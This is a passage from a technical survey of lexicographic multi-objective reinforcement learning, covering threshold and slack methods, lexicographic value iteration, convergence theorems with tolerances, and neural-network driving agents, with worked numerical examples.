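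Tasks with several agents have the same difficulty. Tercan and Prabhu report that Hayes and colleagues applied TLQ to such a task in 2020 and handled the growing number of thresholds with a heuristic that adjusts them dynamically. This saves the designer from setting every threshold by hand, but it makes learning less stable. Moving a threshold changes which actions pass, so the values already learned for the lower objectives describe behaviour that the agent no longer follows.

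*gTLO* (generalised thresholded lexicographic ordering) makes the threshold an input to a neural network, so that one network learns the policies for many thresholds. The first layers process the state, and then a separate branch estimates the values for each objective. The branch for objective 1 needs no threshold, but the branch for objective 2 receives τ₁, because τ₁ determines which actions the agent may choose from. With more objectives, each branch would receive the thresholds for all the objectives ranked above its own. During training, the agent draws a random threshold for each episode. Afterwards, a user can enter any threshold in the training range and get the matching policy without further learning.

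Dornheim, who developed the method, tested it on a version of Deep Sea Treasure in which the agent sees only an 84-by-84-pixel greyscale image. The thresholds came from 100 evenly spaced values between 0.5 and 100, so the method needed the range of the treasure values but not the values themselves. Each method had ten runs of 250,000 steps. dTLQ is an earlier neural-network version of TLQ that trains a separate network for each threshold.

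| Method | Hypervolume (maximum 1,155) | Share of the ten policies found |
|---|---|---|
| *gTLO*, one network | 1,154.6 | 0.98 |
| *gTLO*, separate networks | 1,150 | 0.98 |
| dTLQ, separate networks | 907.7 | 0.66 |
| Weighted sum, one network | 762 | 0.20 |

Sharing one network made little difference to the final result, but it cut the average number of steps needed to first find the full front from about 142,000 with separate networks to 61,000. Sharing can't explain the lead over dTLQ, since *gTLO* with separate networks was just as far ahead. One possible explanation is the restricted update, since Dornheim found that using separate maxima for each objective badly damaged learning once the network had to cover many thresholds. But the two programs came from different code bases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the update.

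A second test used a simulated factory process that presses a sheet of metal into a cup. The agent sets the force on the edge of the sheet five times per cup and tries to get walls of even thickness with little material. Friction varies at random between cups, and the agent doesn't know its value when it first sets the force. Separate networks performed better early in training, but the shared network had the best results after about 1,250 cups. Weighted sums again found solutions only near the two ends of the front. Both tests had two objectives and so only one threshold, so they don't show how well one network handles several thresholds.

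### Recent work

Researchers still use thresholds to test value-based methods. The 2025 experiments of Ding and colleagues, for example, use a utility function derived from TLO. Newer algorithms tend to replace the filter. *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues) presents a value-based method that accepts any given utility function, including non-linear ones, and maximises its average over episodes (the ESR criterion). *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues) keeps the strict priorities but adjusts the policy directly instead of learning values and filtering actions.

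Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out a practical drawback that earlier papers had overlooked. If a threshold applies to a total that builds up during the episode, the agent generally has to know how much it has collected so far, so it needs the reward signal even after it has stopped learning. An ordinary agent doesn't, so engineers can use thermal cameras and motion sensors to train a robot to fold clothes or open doors and then remove the equipment, whereas a robot with such a threshold would have to keep it.

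Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards and using its predictions after deployment. If rewards are random and each episode matters, the agent should also use the predictions during training. In their example, a policy that learned from the true rewards earns a utility of 4 per episode with access to them, but only 2 on average when it relies on predictions. A policy suited to the predictions earns 3.

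## Slack from the best achievable value: lexicographic value iteration

A car that must arrive within 30 minutes has plenty of freedom on a quiet day, when the fastest route takes 15 minutes, and none on a congested day, when it takes 40. If the car may instead take up to 20% longer than the fastest route, it has 18 minutes on the quiet day and 48 on the congested one. The designer can set this kind of slack without knowing what is achievable, but the agent has to compute the best achievable value before it can apply the slack.

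Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, built a planning method on this idea. They considered strict lexicographic order too rigid because it rules out accepting a minimal risk even for a large saving in cost. Their main example is a car that can drive itself on some roads. If the driver is tired, using those roads should come first, with no slack. If the driver is alert, travel time should come first, perhaps with some slack so that the car can still favour those roads.

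### The model

The lexicographic Markov decision process (LMDP) of Wray and colleagues adds three parts to a MOMDP with finitely many states and actions: a slack δᵢ ≥ 0 for each objective, a partition of the states into regions, and a priority order over the objectives for each region. Tercan and Prabhu later used the same name for a model with thresholds instead of slacks.

Each slack is a fixed amount in its objective's own units, so a designer who wants to set it as a percentage has to find the best value first and then convert. For the quiet day above, a 20% slack is δ = 3 minutes.

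The priorities depend on the region. A factory might put quality first, with no slack, at the critical stages of production. At other stages, it might put cost first but allow some slack to improve time and quality. If there is only one region, the same order applies everywhere.

### The procedure

Lexicographic value iteration (LVI) computes a policy for this model. Unlike Q-learning, it requires the transition probabilities. It builds on value iteration, the standard name for applying the Bellman equation to a table of values until the table stops changing. With one region, LVI works as follows:

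1. Run value iteration for objective 1 with all actions available, until the values V₁ have converged.
2. In each state, keep the actions whose value is within η₁ of the best:
   A₂(s) = { a : max_b Q₁(s, b) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η₁ }
3. Run value iteration for objective 2, with only the actions in A₂(s) available in each state.
4. From these actions, keep those within η₂ of the best remaining Q₂, and continue with objective 3. The last objective has no filter after it and determines the action.

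The single-choice slack η in these steps has to be smaller than the designer's slack δ because LVI computes Q₁ as if the agent will act optimally for objective 1 from the next state on. In fact, the agent applies the same filter in the next state and may give up a little more of objective 1's value there.

### How small losses add up

Let D be the largest total loss on objective 1 from any state, that is, the largest gap between the best value V₁(s) and the value that the final policy really achieves. The action the agent takes in s costs at most η compared with the best action. From the next state on, it loses at most D, which γ discounts. So

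D ≤ η + γD, and therefore D ≤ η / (1 − γ).

Wray and colleagues reach the same result by writing out the losses one step at a time, as the sum η + γη + γ²η + … If the total loss may be at most δ, it is enough to set

η = (1 − γ)δ.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 10, each choice may give up only 0.1.

This guarantee holds from every state, not only from the initial one. For objective 2, though, the slack is measured from the best value among the actions that remain after restricting them for objective 1. A small δ₂ therefore doesn't limit how much value objective 2 loses because of that restriction.

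The rule is safe because it allows for an agent that gives up the full η at every step forever, which few tasks involve. On a trip of 20 decisions with γ = 0.99, the losses can add up to at most 1.8, so at least 8.2 of the permitted 10 goes unused. The rule also spreads the slack evenly over all choices, whereas a useful detour often requires giving up a lot of value at one junction and none afterwards.

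### A road example

A car drives from home to the office, either over a bridge or along a bypass. After the bridge, it can take a street or a tunnel. Objective 1 is travel time and objective 2 is the driver's effort, which is zero on roads where the car drives itself. Lower is better for both. The discount factor is 0.9 per road.

| Road | Minutes | Effort | Discounted minutes if the car then takes the fastest way | Minutes above the best |
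|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home to bridge | 5 | 5 | 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 | 0 |
| Home to bypass | 8 | 0 | 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 17 | 3 |
| Bridge to office by street | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Bridge to office by tunnel | 10.8 | 0 | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| Bypass to office | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If the designer grants a total slack of 10 minutes, the safe rule gives η = 0.1 × 10 = 1. At the bridge, the tunnel is only 0.8 minutes slower than the street, so both pass, and the car takes the tunnel because it requires no effort. At home, the bypass is 3 minutes slower than the bridge and drops out. Other values of η give other routes:

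| η | Route | Discounted minutes | Discounted effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bridge, street | 14 | 14 |
| 1 | bridge, tunnel | 14.72 | 5 |
| 3 | bypass | 17 | 0 |

With the safe rule, the slack changes the route and removes most of the effort, but the car uses only 0.72 of the 10 minutes allowed. The bypass would remove the rest of the effort and use only 3 minutes in total. The filter rejects the bypass regardless of effort, so the car would still cross the bridge if the road there took 500 points of effort instead of 5. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein warn in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* that policies from local filters like this one can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

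A wider slack would be safe on this map because the car makes at most two choices. It loses at most η + 0.9η, so any η up to about 5.2 keeps the total loss below 10 minutes. A map with loops doesn't limit the number of choices, and a wider slack may make the trip longer. In some mazes, using the same wide slack in every state fails altogether.

Wray and colleagues say one can relax the bound in practice. Tercan and Prabhu argue that the slacks that preserve the guarantee are generally too tight for users to express what they want. They also cite Pineda and colleagues, who treated slack as a series of constrained problems and observed that the algorithm can still be useful without the guarantee.

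### Slack on the whole policy

The safe rule leaves no slack when there is no discounting, because 1 − γ is then zero. Miura and colleagues studied undiscounted problems in which an agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. They applied the slack directly to the total expected cost from the starting state. They define the best policy as the one with the lowest expected cost on objective 2 among all policies whose expected cost on objective 1 is at most δ₁ above the minimum.

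In their smallest example, one path to the goal has costs of 0 and 1 for the two objectives, and the other has costs of 1 and 0. The slack on objective 1 is 0.3. An agent that always takes the same path has to take the one with costs 0 and 1, because the other exceeds the slack. An agent that picks the other path with probability 0.3 uses the slack exactly and lowers its expected cost on objective 2 from 1 to 0.7. LVI picks one action per state, so it can't find this policy.

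Miura and colleagues also compared LVI with optimal policies on simulated tasks. In a search for survivors, the objectives were rescue time and fuel. As the slack grew, LVI's results jumped from one combination of time and fuel to another, while the optimal policies traded them more gradually. On an empty race track, LVI gave up no time for its two lower objectives, smooth driving and avoiding unsafe places, but its results on these were not significantly different from the optimal ones. On two other tracks, the values were similar but LVI's fluctuated more. In all these comparisons, η was equal to δ, so LVI's limit was much looser than the safe rule would have allowed.

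This kind of slack limits only the average loss, as under SER. With the random policy above, three trips in ten lose 1 on objective 1, which is more than the slack of 0.3.

### Convergence with one priority order

LVI converges if the objectives have the same order in every state. As in the 1998 paper, the argument treats each objective in turn as an ordinary single-reward problem.

In practice, the algorithm has to stop after finitely many rounds. Wray and colleagues stop when no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ)/γ in a round, which guarantees that all values are within ε of their limits. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the largest allowed change is about 0.001. Positive slack helps because two actions with equal true values both pass once their estimates are close enough. In the 1998 algorithm without a cap, one of them might never pass. An action whose true value is almost exactly η below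 the best can still wrongly pass or fail.

### Priorities that differ between regions

With several regions, LVI plans for one region at a time and holds the values in the others fixed. It cycles through the regions until the values stop changing.

The contraction argument still works within a region, but Wray and colleagues need an assumption, which they call "Proper Partitions", to extend it across regions. It requires the region with the largest error to converge first and then stay fixed while the others converge. Their example is a region that contains the goal. Other regions depend on its values, so they can converge after it does.

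Without such a condition, LVI may never converge. One example has two states, x and y, in different regions, with no slack and γ = 0.9. Objective 1 ranks first in x, and objective 2 ranks first in y. In x, the agent can stop and receive 1 on objective 1 and −10 on objective 2, or move to y. In y, it can stop and receive 10 on objective 1 and −5 on objective 2, or move to x. Moving gives a reward of 0 on both objectives.

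- If the agent would stop in y, then in x it should move to y, because 0.9 × 10 = 9 is better than 1.
- If it would move in x, then in y it should move back, because going round forever costs nothing and stopping costs 5.
- If it would move in y, then in x it should stop, because 1 is better than going round for nothing.
- If it would stop in x, then in y it should stop too, because −5 is better than 0.9 × (−10) = −9.

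This leads back to the first case, so no combination of choices is stable and there is nothing for LVI to converge to.

Wray and colleagues prove that the policy LVI returns corresponds to a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each region is a player. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own choices. The game in the example with x and y has no such equilibrium unless the players choose at random.

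They also use the regions to prove that LVI can find policies that a weighted sum can't. In their example, LVI returns a policy that stays put in all four states of a small problem. For a weighted sum to produce that policy, the weight on objective 1 has to be exactly ⅓ for two of the states and exactly ⅔ for the other two. The proof compares a single set of weights with priorities that vary by region, so it doesn't show that a weighted sum would fail if its weights also varied by region.

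Even if the values converge, the agent may never reach the goal. The policies in two neighbouring regions can each send it into the other region, because continuing to the goal would worsen the objective ranked first in the current region. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, measured how often this happens. They simulated an underwater robot that collects samples near corals, a warehouse robot and a taxi. Each simulation had three objectives and three kinds of region, and one version of the LMDP planner handled these kinds in order of importance.

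Their own method first plans for each order as if it applied everywhere, then takes each state's action from the plan that matches its region. Next, it looks for states from which the combined policy can never reach the goal. If there are any, it keeps the actions in the more important regions and replans the less important regions, adding more regions to the replanning until no such states remain.

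| Method | Samples: goal reached | Warehouse: goal reached | Taxi: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDP planner, one kind of region after another | 39.2% | 28.3% | 88.7% |
| Combined plans without repair | 88.4% | 83% | 95.2% |
| Combined plans with repair | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figures are averages over 100 trials in five versions of each task. The LMDP planner was Rustagi and colleagues' adaptation, so its results may not carry over to the original LVI, which goes through the regions repeatedly. Their guarantee that the repair works assumes that the given ranking of regions allows a policy without dead ends. When the program inferred each state's region from ten expert trips, the taxi reached its goal only 62.8% of the time.

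### Semi-autonomous driving

Wray and colleagues tested LVI on OpenStreetMap road maps of parts of ten US cities. Each state records the previous and current intersection, whether the driver is tired, and whether the car is driving itself. At each intersection, an action selects the next road and whether the car drives itself. The car can drive itself only where the speed limit is at least 30 miles per hour. An attentive driver becomes tired with probability 0.1.

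The time cost of a road is the driving time in seconds plus 5 seconds for traffic lights, turns and delays. The fatigue cost is proportional to the time on the road if the driver is tired, and close to zero otherwise. Time is ranked first while the driver is attentive, with a slack of 10 seconds, and fatigue is ranked first once the driver is tired. In this model, drivers go from attentive to tired but not back. The values for tired drivers therefore don't depend on those for attentive drivers and can converge first, as the convergence result requires.

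On a map of the streets north of Boston Common, the policy took a more direct route when the driver was attentive and a longer one, on which the car could drive itself, when the driver was tired. This shows that the conditional priorities work as intended. It is weaker evidence about the slack, because the paper does not compare routes with and without it or report the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the safe rule would reduce a slack of 10 seconds to 0.1 seconds per choice, while every extra road adds at least 5 seconds.

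The numerical results concern computing time. The table lists four of the ten cities, with times in seconds.

| City | States | Weighted sum | LVI | LVI on a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 400 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Austin | 1,880 | 99.4 | 433.3 | 29.8 |
| Boston | 2,764 | 10,595.5 | 11,480.9 | 393.2 |
| New York | 3,608 | 14,521.8 | 16,218.5 | 525.7 |

Across all ten cities, LVI took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as planning with a weighted sum. Running LVI on a graphics processor, which updates many states at once, made it about 30 times faster on the largest maps but slightly slower on the smallest.

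A real car can't observe whether its driver is tired. In *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray and Zilberstein therefore gave the car a sensor that is right 75% of the time, so it has to plan with a probability that the driver is tired. They used a single priority order, partly to avoid the assumption about regions, and proved the same bound on the slack.

Planning for every possible probability takes too long, so their faster method uses a sample of them and reduces the slack to allow for the resulting error:

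η = max( 0, (1 − γ)δ − d (R_max − R_min) / (1 − γ) )

Here d measures how far a probability can be from the nearest one in the sample, and R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for the objective. With γ = 0.99, δ = 10 and R_max − R_min = 1, the first term is 0.1 and the second is 100d. Slack remains only if d is below 0.001, so with a coarser sample the method reverts to strict lexicographic order.

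### Other orders and other costs

Wray (2019), in *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy*, later replaced the single list of objectives with a directed acyclic graph in which each objective still has its own slack. A designer can then leave two objectives unranked relative to each other.

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025) combined ordinary total costs with objectives that count only the worst single step, such as the tightest gap a robot has to pass through. The expected worst cost cannot be calculated from the expected values of the next states, so they add the worst cost so far to the state. However, once a robot has passed the tightest gap, easier steps add nothing to its worst cost, so it can go round in circles without reaching its goal. They prevent this by limiting the number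 of steps.

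## Small tolerances and proofs of convergence

Strict lexicographic order allows no trade-offs between objectives, but an agent that learns from samples still needs a small tolerance to follow it. Suppose two routes have the same true safety value of 10, and after some training the agent estimates them at 10.003 and 9.998. If the agent compares these estimates exactly, it chooses the first route for safety and never considers speed, the lower-ranked objective. More training shrinks the difference without removing it, and later samples may reverse it, so the agent's choice depends on sampling noise.

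Skalse and colleagues therefore keep an action if its estimated value is within a small tolerance η of the best. With η = 0.01, the agent keeps both routes and takes the faster one.

### The algorithm

The agent keeps one table of Q-values per objective and filters actions as lexicographic value iteration does, with the tolerance η as the slack. A₁(s) contains all actions available in state s, A₂(s) contains those that pass the filter for objective 1, and so on.

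The agent also filters by the last objective, then picks at random from the remaining actions. With a small probability it ignores the filters and tries any action. Skalse and colleagues call this a lexicographic bandit algorithm, after the "bandit" problem of choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The term covers any rule that eventually chooses by these filters.

The probability of a random action must fall to zero, but its sum over time must be infinite. A probability of 1/n on the nth visit to a state meets both requirements. With 1/n² the sum is finite, so the agent might try an action a few times early on and never return to it.

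After each step, the agent updates every table. The rule that Skalse and colleagues call Lexicographic Q-Learning is

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α [ rᵢ + γᵢ max over b in Aᵢ(s′) of Qᵢ(s′, b) − Qᵢ(s, a) ]

For objective 1, the update is ordinary Q-learning. For objective 2, the maximum covers only actions whose value on objective 1 is within η of the best. Each objective can have its own discount factor γᵢ, so the agent may look further ahead for safety than for speed.

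The method also works with other update rules. SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent takes next. Expected SARSA averages the values of the actions the agent might take, weighted by their probabilities. Neither needs a filter inside the update, because the filter already influences which action the agent takes next.

The maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, and double Q-learning addresses this different problem. The agent keeps two tables per objective and tosses a coin to decide which one to update. It uses the table being updated to select the best permitted next action and takes that action's value from the other table. The agent chooses how to act using the average of the two tables.

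### The convergence theorem

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues covers Lexicographic Q-Learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA. It states that the agent converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if

1. there are finitely many states and actions;
2. all rewards are bounded;
3. every discount factor is below 1, or every policy reaches a terminal state with probability 1;
4. the learning rates for each state and action lie between 0 and 1 and, with probability 1, have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares;
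5. the tolerance is positive but smaller than the smallest gap between action values:
   0 < η < min over i, s and a ≠ a′ of |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a′)|

Here qᵢ stands for the true values. Theorem 2 gives the same result for Double Q-learning. Conditions 1 to 4 are much like those for a single reward. Condition 4 also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, because an entry's learning rate is zero whenever the agent does not update it.

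The proof is by induction on the objectives. With Lexicographic Q-Learning, the table for objective 1 follows the ordinary Q-learning rule, so it converges to the true values. Let e be the largest current error in this table, and let g be the true gap between the best and next best values in a state. Two estimates can be wrong by e in opposite directions, so a best action is certain to pass once 2e ≤ η, and a worse action is certain to fail once g − 2e > η. Since e shrinks to zero, both inequalities eventually hold if η is positive and smaller than g.

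From that moment, A₂(s) contains exactly the best actions for objective 1. The update for objective 2 becomes ordinary Q-learning on a shorter list of actions, and it converges regardless of the errors already in the table. The same reasoning then applies to objective 3.

The positive tolerance η fixes a gap in the 1998 argument, where two tied actions could have estimates of γⁿ and 2γⁿ after n rounds and never become equal. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, the difference drops below the tolerance after 44 rounds, and from then on the agent chooses between the two actions by objective 2.

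SARSA is harder because its table for objective 1 depends on the agent's later choices, including those it makes for objective 2. Condition 5 appears too weak for it. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can work for a reward of 1 per step on objective 1, or stop and receive 9 at once. Stopping also earns 10 on objective 2, and working earns 0. Working forever is worth 10 on objective 1, so the gap is 1 and condition 5 permits a tolerance of 0.5.

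If the agent usually chooses to stop during early training, SARSA values one more step of work at 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, because its estimate assumes the agent will stop right afterwards. This is within the 0.5 tolerance of the value of stopping, which is 9, so the agent chooses by objective 2 and stops. Stopping keeps the estimate for working near 9.1, so the agent never learns that working forever is better. Expected SARSA has the same problem. Lexicographic Q-Learning avoids it because its maximum raises the value of working to 10. To avoid it with SARSA, the tolerance in this example would have to be below 0.1, which is 1 − γ times the gap between 10 and 9.

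### Exact ties and unknown gaps

A more basic problem is that Condition 5, taken literally, limits the theorem to cases where the lower objectives make no difference. If two actions tie exactly on any objective in any state, the smallest gap is 0, and no positive tolerance is smaller than that, so the condition fails. If there are no exact ties, objective 1 alone determines the best action in every state.

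It even excludes every task with a terminal state and more than one action. Skalse and colleagues define a terminal state as one in which every action leads back to the same state with no reward, so all the actions there tie with a value of 0.

The obvious repair is to take the minimum only over pairs of actions whose values differ. The argument for Lexicographic Q-Learning then works as before, because tied actions both pass once the errors are small enough. Skalse and colleagues don't make this change in Theorem 1, whose condition covers all pairs of different actions.

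A designer can't check the repaired condition either. Skalse and colleagues call it "quite strong" and acknowledge that one generally can't determine the upper limit in advance. The gap is a difference between true values, which the agent is trying to learn. The estimates available during training aren't enough to identify the gap, since an estimated difference of 0.001 may be a tie with noise or a real gap of 0.001.

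Real differences between action values can be tiny. Suppose the only reward on objective 1 is 1 for reaching a distant goal, with γ = 0.9. If the goal's discounted value is 0.9ⁿ, wasting one step reduces that value by 0.9ⁿ × 0.1. For n = 100, this is less than three millionths. With a tolerance of 0.01, the filter lets the agent waste a step once n reaches 22.

### Guarantees for any tolerance

Because of this difficulty, Skalse and colleagues also prove a weaker result, Proposition 1, which drops condition 5. For any η > 0, it states that

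J₁(π\*) − J₁(πₜ) ≤ η / (1 − γ) − λₜ

J₂(π\*) − J₂(πₜ) ≤ η / (1 − γ) − μₜ

Jᵢ is the expected return on objective i from the start of the task, π\* is a lexicographically optimal policy and πₜ is the agent's policy at time t. Because λₜ and μₜ tend to zero, the proposition limits the eventual loss, but it does not establish how long the agent takes to reach that limit or how it behaves in the meantime.

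The loss on objective 1 is bounded by the same sum of small losses as in lexicographic value iteration. With a tolerance of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100, so the agent may lose up to a tenth of the maximum return. A tolerance of 0.01 lowers the bound to 1.

The starving ass shows that the loss can come close to this limit. With γ = 0.95, eating is worth 10 and waiting one step before eating is worth 9.5, a gap of 0.5. If the tolerance is 0.51, waiting passes the filter, and an ass that uses Lexicographic Q-Learning waits forever to protect the plates. It loses all 10 units of food, and the limit is 0.51 / 0.05 = 10.2. If the tolerance is 0.49, waiting fails the filter, so the ass eats at once and loses nothing.

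The guarantee for objective 2 is relative to the lexicographically optimal policy, which may itself do badly on objective 2. A wide tolerance on objective 1 can only add to the actions available when the agent turns to objective 2. Once the estimates are accurate, the actions that are best for objective 1 remain available, so the agent either takes one of them or takes another that is at least about as good for objective 2. Any loss on objective 2 comes only from that objective's own filter.

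Objective 3 has no such protection, as a single choice between two actions shows.

| Action | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| Right | 9.95 | 8 | 0 |

Strict order selects left. With a tolerance of 0.1, right also passes on objective 1 and then eliminates left on objective 2, so the agent receives 0 on objective 3 instead of 100. The loss equals left's value on objective 3, which could be arbitrarily large, so no limit on it that depends only on η and γ can hold here. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend the proposition for problems with two objectives, or for designers who care mainly about the top two.

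### Tolerances that shrink with experience

An agent could start with a wide tolerance and narrow it as its estimates improve, eventually bringing it below any real gap between action values. Skalse and colleagues assume a constant tolerance in their main text and relax this in the supplement. But if the tolerance shrinks faster than the errors, the agent will stop treating tied actions as tied. The error of a simple average of n samples falls roughly as 1/√n, so after 10,000 samples it might be 0.01. A tolerance of 1/n would be 0.0001, far too small to cover the error. In Q-learning, the errors can shrink even more slowly because each estimate depends on others.

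In *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025) tie the tolerance to the uncertainty of the estimates. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features of the state and action. A finite lookup table is the special case with one feature per state-action pair. Training consists of K episodes of H steps each.

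At every step, the agent narrows its list of actions in stages. In stage 1 it checks whether the uncertainty of any remaining action exceeds ½, in stage 2 whether it exceeds ¼, and so on. If an action exceeds the threshold, the agent takes that action to learn more about it. Otherwise it filters the list objective by objective, with a tolerance proportional to the current level of uncertainty, and moves on to the next stage. Once the uncertainty of every remaining action is at most 1/√K, the agent filters one last time and picks at random from the actions that are left.

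The filters are wider for lower objectives. Their width depends on a number λ, which limits how much an action can gain on one objective for each unit it loses on a more important one. (It has nothing to do with the λₜ of Proposition 1.) Relative to each other, the tolerances for objectives 1, 2 and 3 are

2, 2 + 4λ and 2 + 4λ + 4λ².

In the example with left and right, choosing right over left gains 3 on objective 2 and loses 0.05 on objective 1, so λ must be at least 60. If the tolerance for objective 1 is 0.1, the tolerance for objective 2 is then 12.1, so the agent does not rule out left. It can rule out right once the tolerance for objective 1 falls below 0.05.

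This makes a guarantee possible for every objective, including the third. Xue and colleagues measure regret, the total amount by which the agent falls short of a lexicographically optimal policy over all K episodes. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the regret for objective i is at most

(1 + λ + … + λⁱ⁻¹) √(d²H⁴K).

Since this limit grows with the square root of K, the limit on average shortfall per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. But the factor in front grows quickly for lower-ranked objectives. With λ = 60, it is 1 for objective 1, 61 for objective 2 and 3,661 for objective 3.

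The designer also has to supply λ, which, like the smallest gap, depends on the true values. If the linear model is only approximately right, Xue and colleagues add a term to their bound that grows in proportion to K, so the bound no longer guarantees that the average shortfall approaches zero.

### Learning time with many objectives

Skalse and colleagues found in experiments that learning time grew more slowly than the number of objectives, and they regard this as encouraging for larger problems.

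This result may depend on how often actions tie. If few actions come within the tolerance of the best, the first few objectives determine most choices and the rest have little effect. In tasks with many exact ties, the lower-ranked objectives affect more choices, and learning may take longer. Either way, the agent updates a table for every objective at every step, so the computation per step grows in proportion to the number of objectives.

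### Strict order is not a threshold

In a footnote, Skalse and colleagues describe the 1998 algorithm as a special case of theirs that uses Lexicographic Q-Learning with a tolerance of zero. This description fits the uncapped learning rule of Gábor and colleagues but omits their cap. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this special case because it requires a positive tolerance.

Tercan and Prabhu object that a very small tolerance avoids the difficulties of relaxed objectives only by not relaxing them. An agent with such a tolerance always maximizes objective 1, even if the designer would accept less. Tercan and Prabhu want to treat all values above a threshold as equal, so in their view the convergence theorem applies to a different problem.

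A designer can close part of the gap by adding the safety reward collected so far to the state and giving the capped total as a reward when the episode ends. Maximising this new reward in strict order is the thresholded problem under ESR. However, this enlarges the state space, and rare failures can still break the ties that let objective 2 affect the choice of action.

Some tasks also call for strict order. Skalse and colleagues describe a designer who wants a policy to be as safe as possible but can't choose a sensible threshold because they don't know what level of safety is attainable. They also suggest adding lower-ranked rewards as hints to guide learning, since these can't pull the agent away from its main objective. However, the method does not guarantee safety until training ends.

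All these filters have to check actions one by one, which Qiu and colleagues point out restricts them to discrete sets of actions. They can be used to choose between three lanes for a car, but controlling a continuous steering angle requires either a coarse list of angles or a method that adjusts the policy directly.

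## Neural-network versions

A lookup table needs an entry for every pair of state and action, which is impractical when the state includes the positions and speeds of 32 cars. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. The agent stores its past steps in a replay buffer and trains the network on random samples from it, moving the outputs towards the usual Q-learning target. It usually computes the targets with an older copy of the network, so that they don't shift at every update.

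An agent with ranked objectives can have one such network per objective. Li and Czarnecki built an early agent of this kind for city driving, based on the 1998 algorithm but without its cap.

### Why the cap works badly with a network

They gave four reasons, two of which already apply with lookup tables. The capped recursion is only an approximation, and learning from samples makes its values too low. Using a neural network adds the other two problems.

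Suppose the safety reward is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the threshold τ is −0.5 and γ is 0.99. A car on an empty road will never collide, so its true value is 0 and its capped value is −0.5. The update computes the target

min(−0.5, 0 + 0.99 × Q̂)

where Q̂ is the network's estimate of the best capped value in the next state. If Q̂ is exactly −0.5, the product is −0.495 and the cap lowers it to −0.5, which is correct. If Q̂ is −0.52, the product is −0.515 and the target is too low. In general, the target is correct only if the network underestimates the capped value by no more than

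(1 − 1/γ) τ

which here is about 0.005. With γ = 0.9 the margin would be about 0.056, but then a collision 30 steps away would count for only 4% of its full weight.

The cap removes overestimates, so they can't offset underestimates. If the estimate is −0.45 half the time and −0.55 the other half, the targets are −0.5 and −0.545, which average −0.522. Later updates start from this lower value, and with the same noise the estimates settle near −0.544. This calculation leaves out the maximum over actions, which pushes noisy estimates up. The cap was supposed to make all safe actions tie at −0.5, but with these errors they no longer do, and noise determines which one looks safest.

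The last reason is that a DQN may never converge to the true values, and Li and Czarnecki found the learned values very inaccurate in practice. If the estimates for all safe actions are 0.6 too low, none of them reaches a fixed threshold of −0.5, even though the network may still rank the actions correctly. If the agent instead compares each action with the best one, an error that is the same for every action does no harm.

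These reasons rest on argument alone, since none of the agents in their experiments used the capped update.

### A slack below the best learned value

Li and Czarnecki's agent learns uncapped values and keeps an action if its value is within a slack η of the best remaining action's value. They describe the method as the Q-learning version of lexicographic value iteration, and it has the same limit on the total loss, η / (1 − γ), if the values are exact. During training they set η to 0.2 for the safety objective. With γ = 0.99 the limit would be 20, but the penalty for a collision is 1, so the guarantee is of no practical use at that setting.

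The filter also affects how the agent explores. A car that acts at random rarely reaches the intersection, so it has little chance to learn the rules that apply there. At each step, the agent can instead choose one objective to explore, apply only the filters for more important objectives, and pick randomly from the actions that pass. A car exploring the traffic rules picks among actions that its safety network rates as acceptable. Early in training those ratings are inaccurate, so exploration can still cause crashes.

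Each objective only has to pass on a list of acceptable actions, which means that a hand-written rule can replace a network. The driving agent had two rules and two learned objectives, in this order:

1. **Lane changes (rule):** exclude changes into a lane that doesn't exist and changes inside an intersection.
2. **Safety (learned):** −1 for a collision, or if the time to a collision is below three seconds and falling.
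3. **Traffic rules (learned):** −1 for failing to yield, up to −1 for being in the wrong lane, and −0.02 for failing to proceed with the right of way.
4. **Comfort and speed (rule):** accelerate up to the speed limit, but avoid harsh actions and lane changes.

Separate networks can also have different inputs. The safety network receives no information about right of way, because it should learn to avoid collisions whoever is at fault.

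Li and Czarnecki divided the safety objective further, by vehicle. Their "factored" Q-functions estimate a separate safety value for each of up to 32 nearby vehicles, as if the others weren't there, so one moment of driving provides up to 32 examples to learn from. In the version they tested, the agent scores each action by the lowest of these values. If accelerating has a value of −0.9 for the car ahead and −0.05 for a car across the intersection, its score is −0.9. This score can be too optimistic. If two cars each pose an independent 30% risk of collision, the total risk is 51%, but the lowest value is only −0.3.

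### Driving through an intersection

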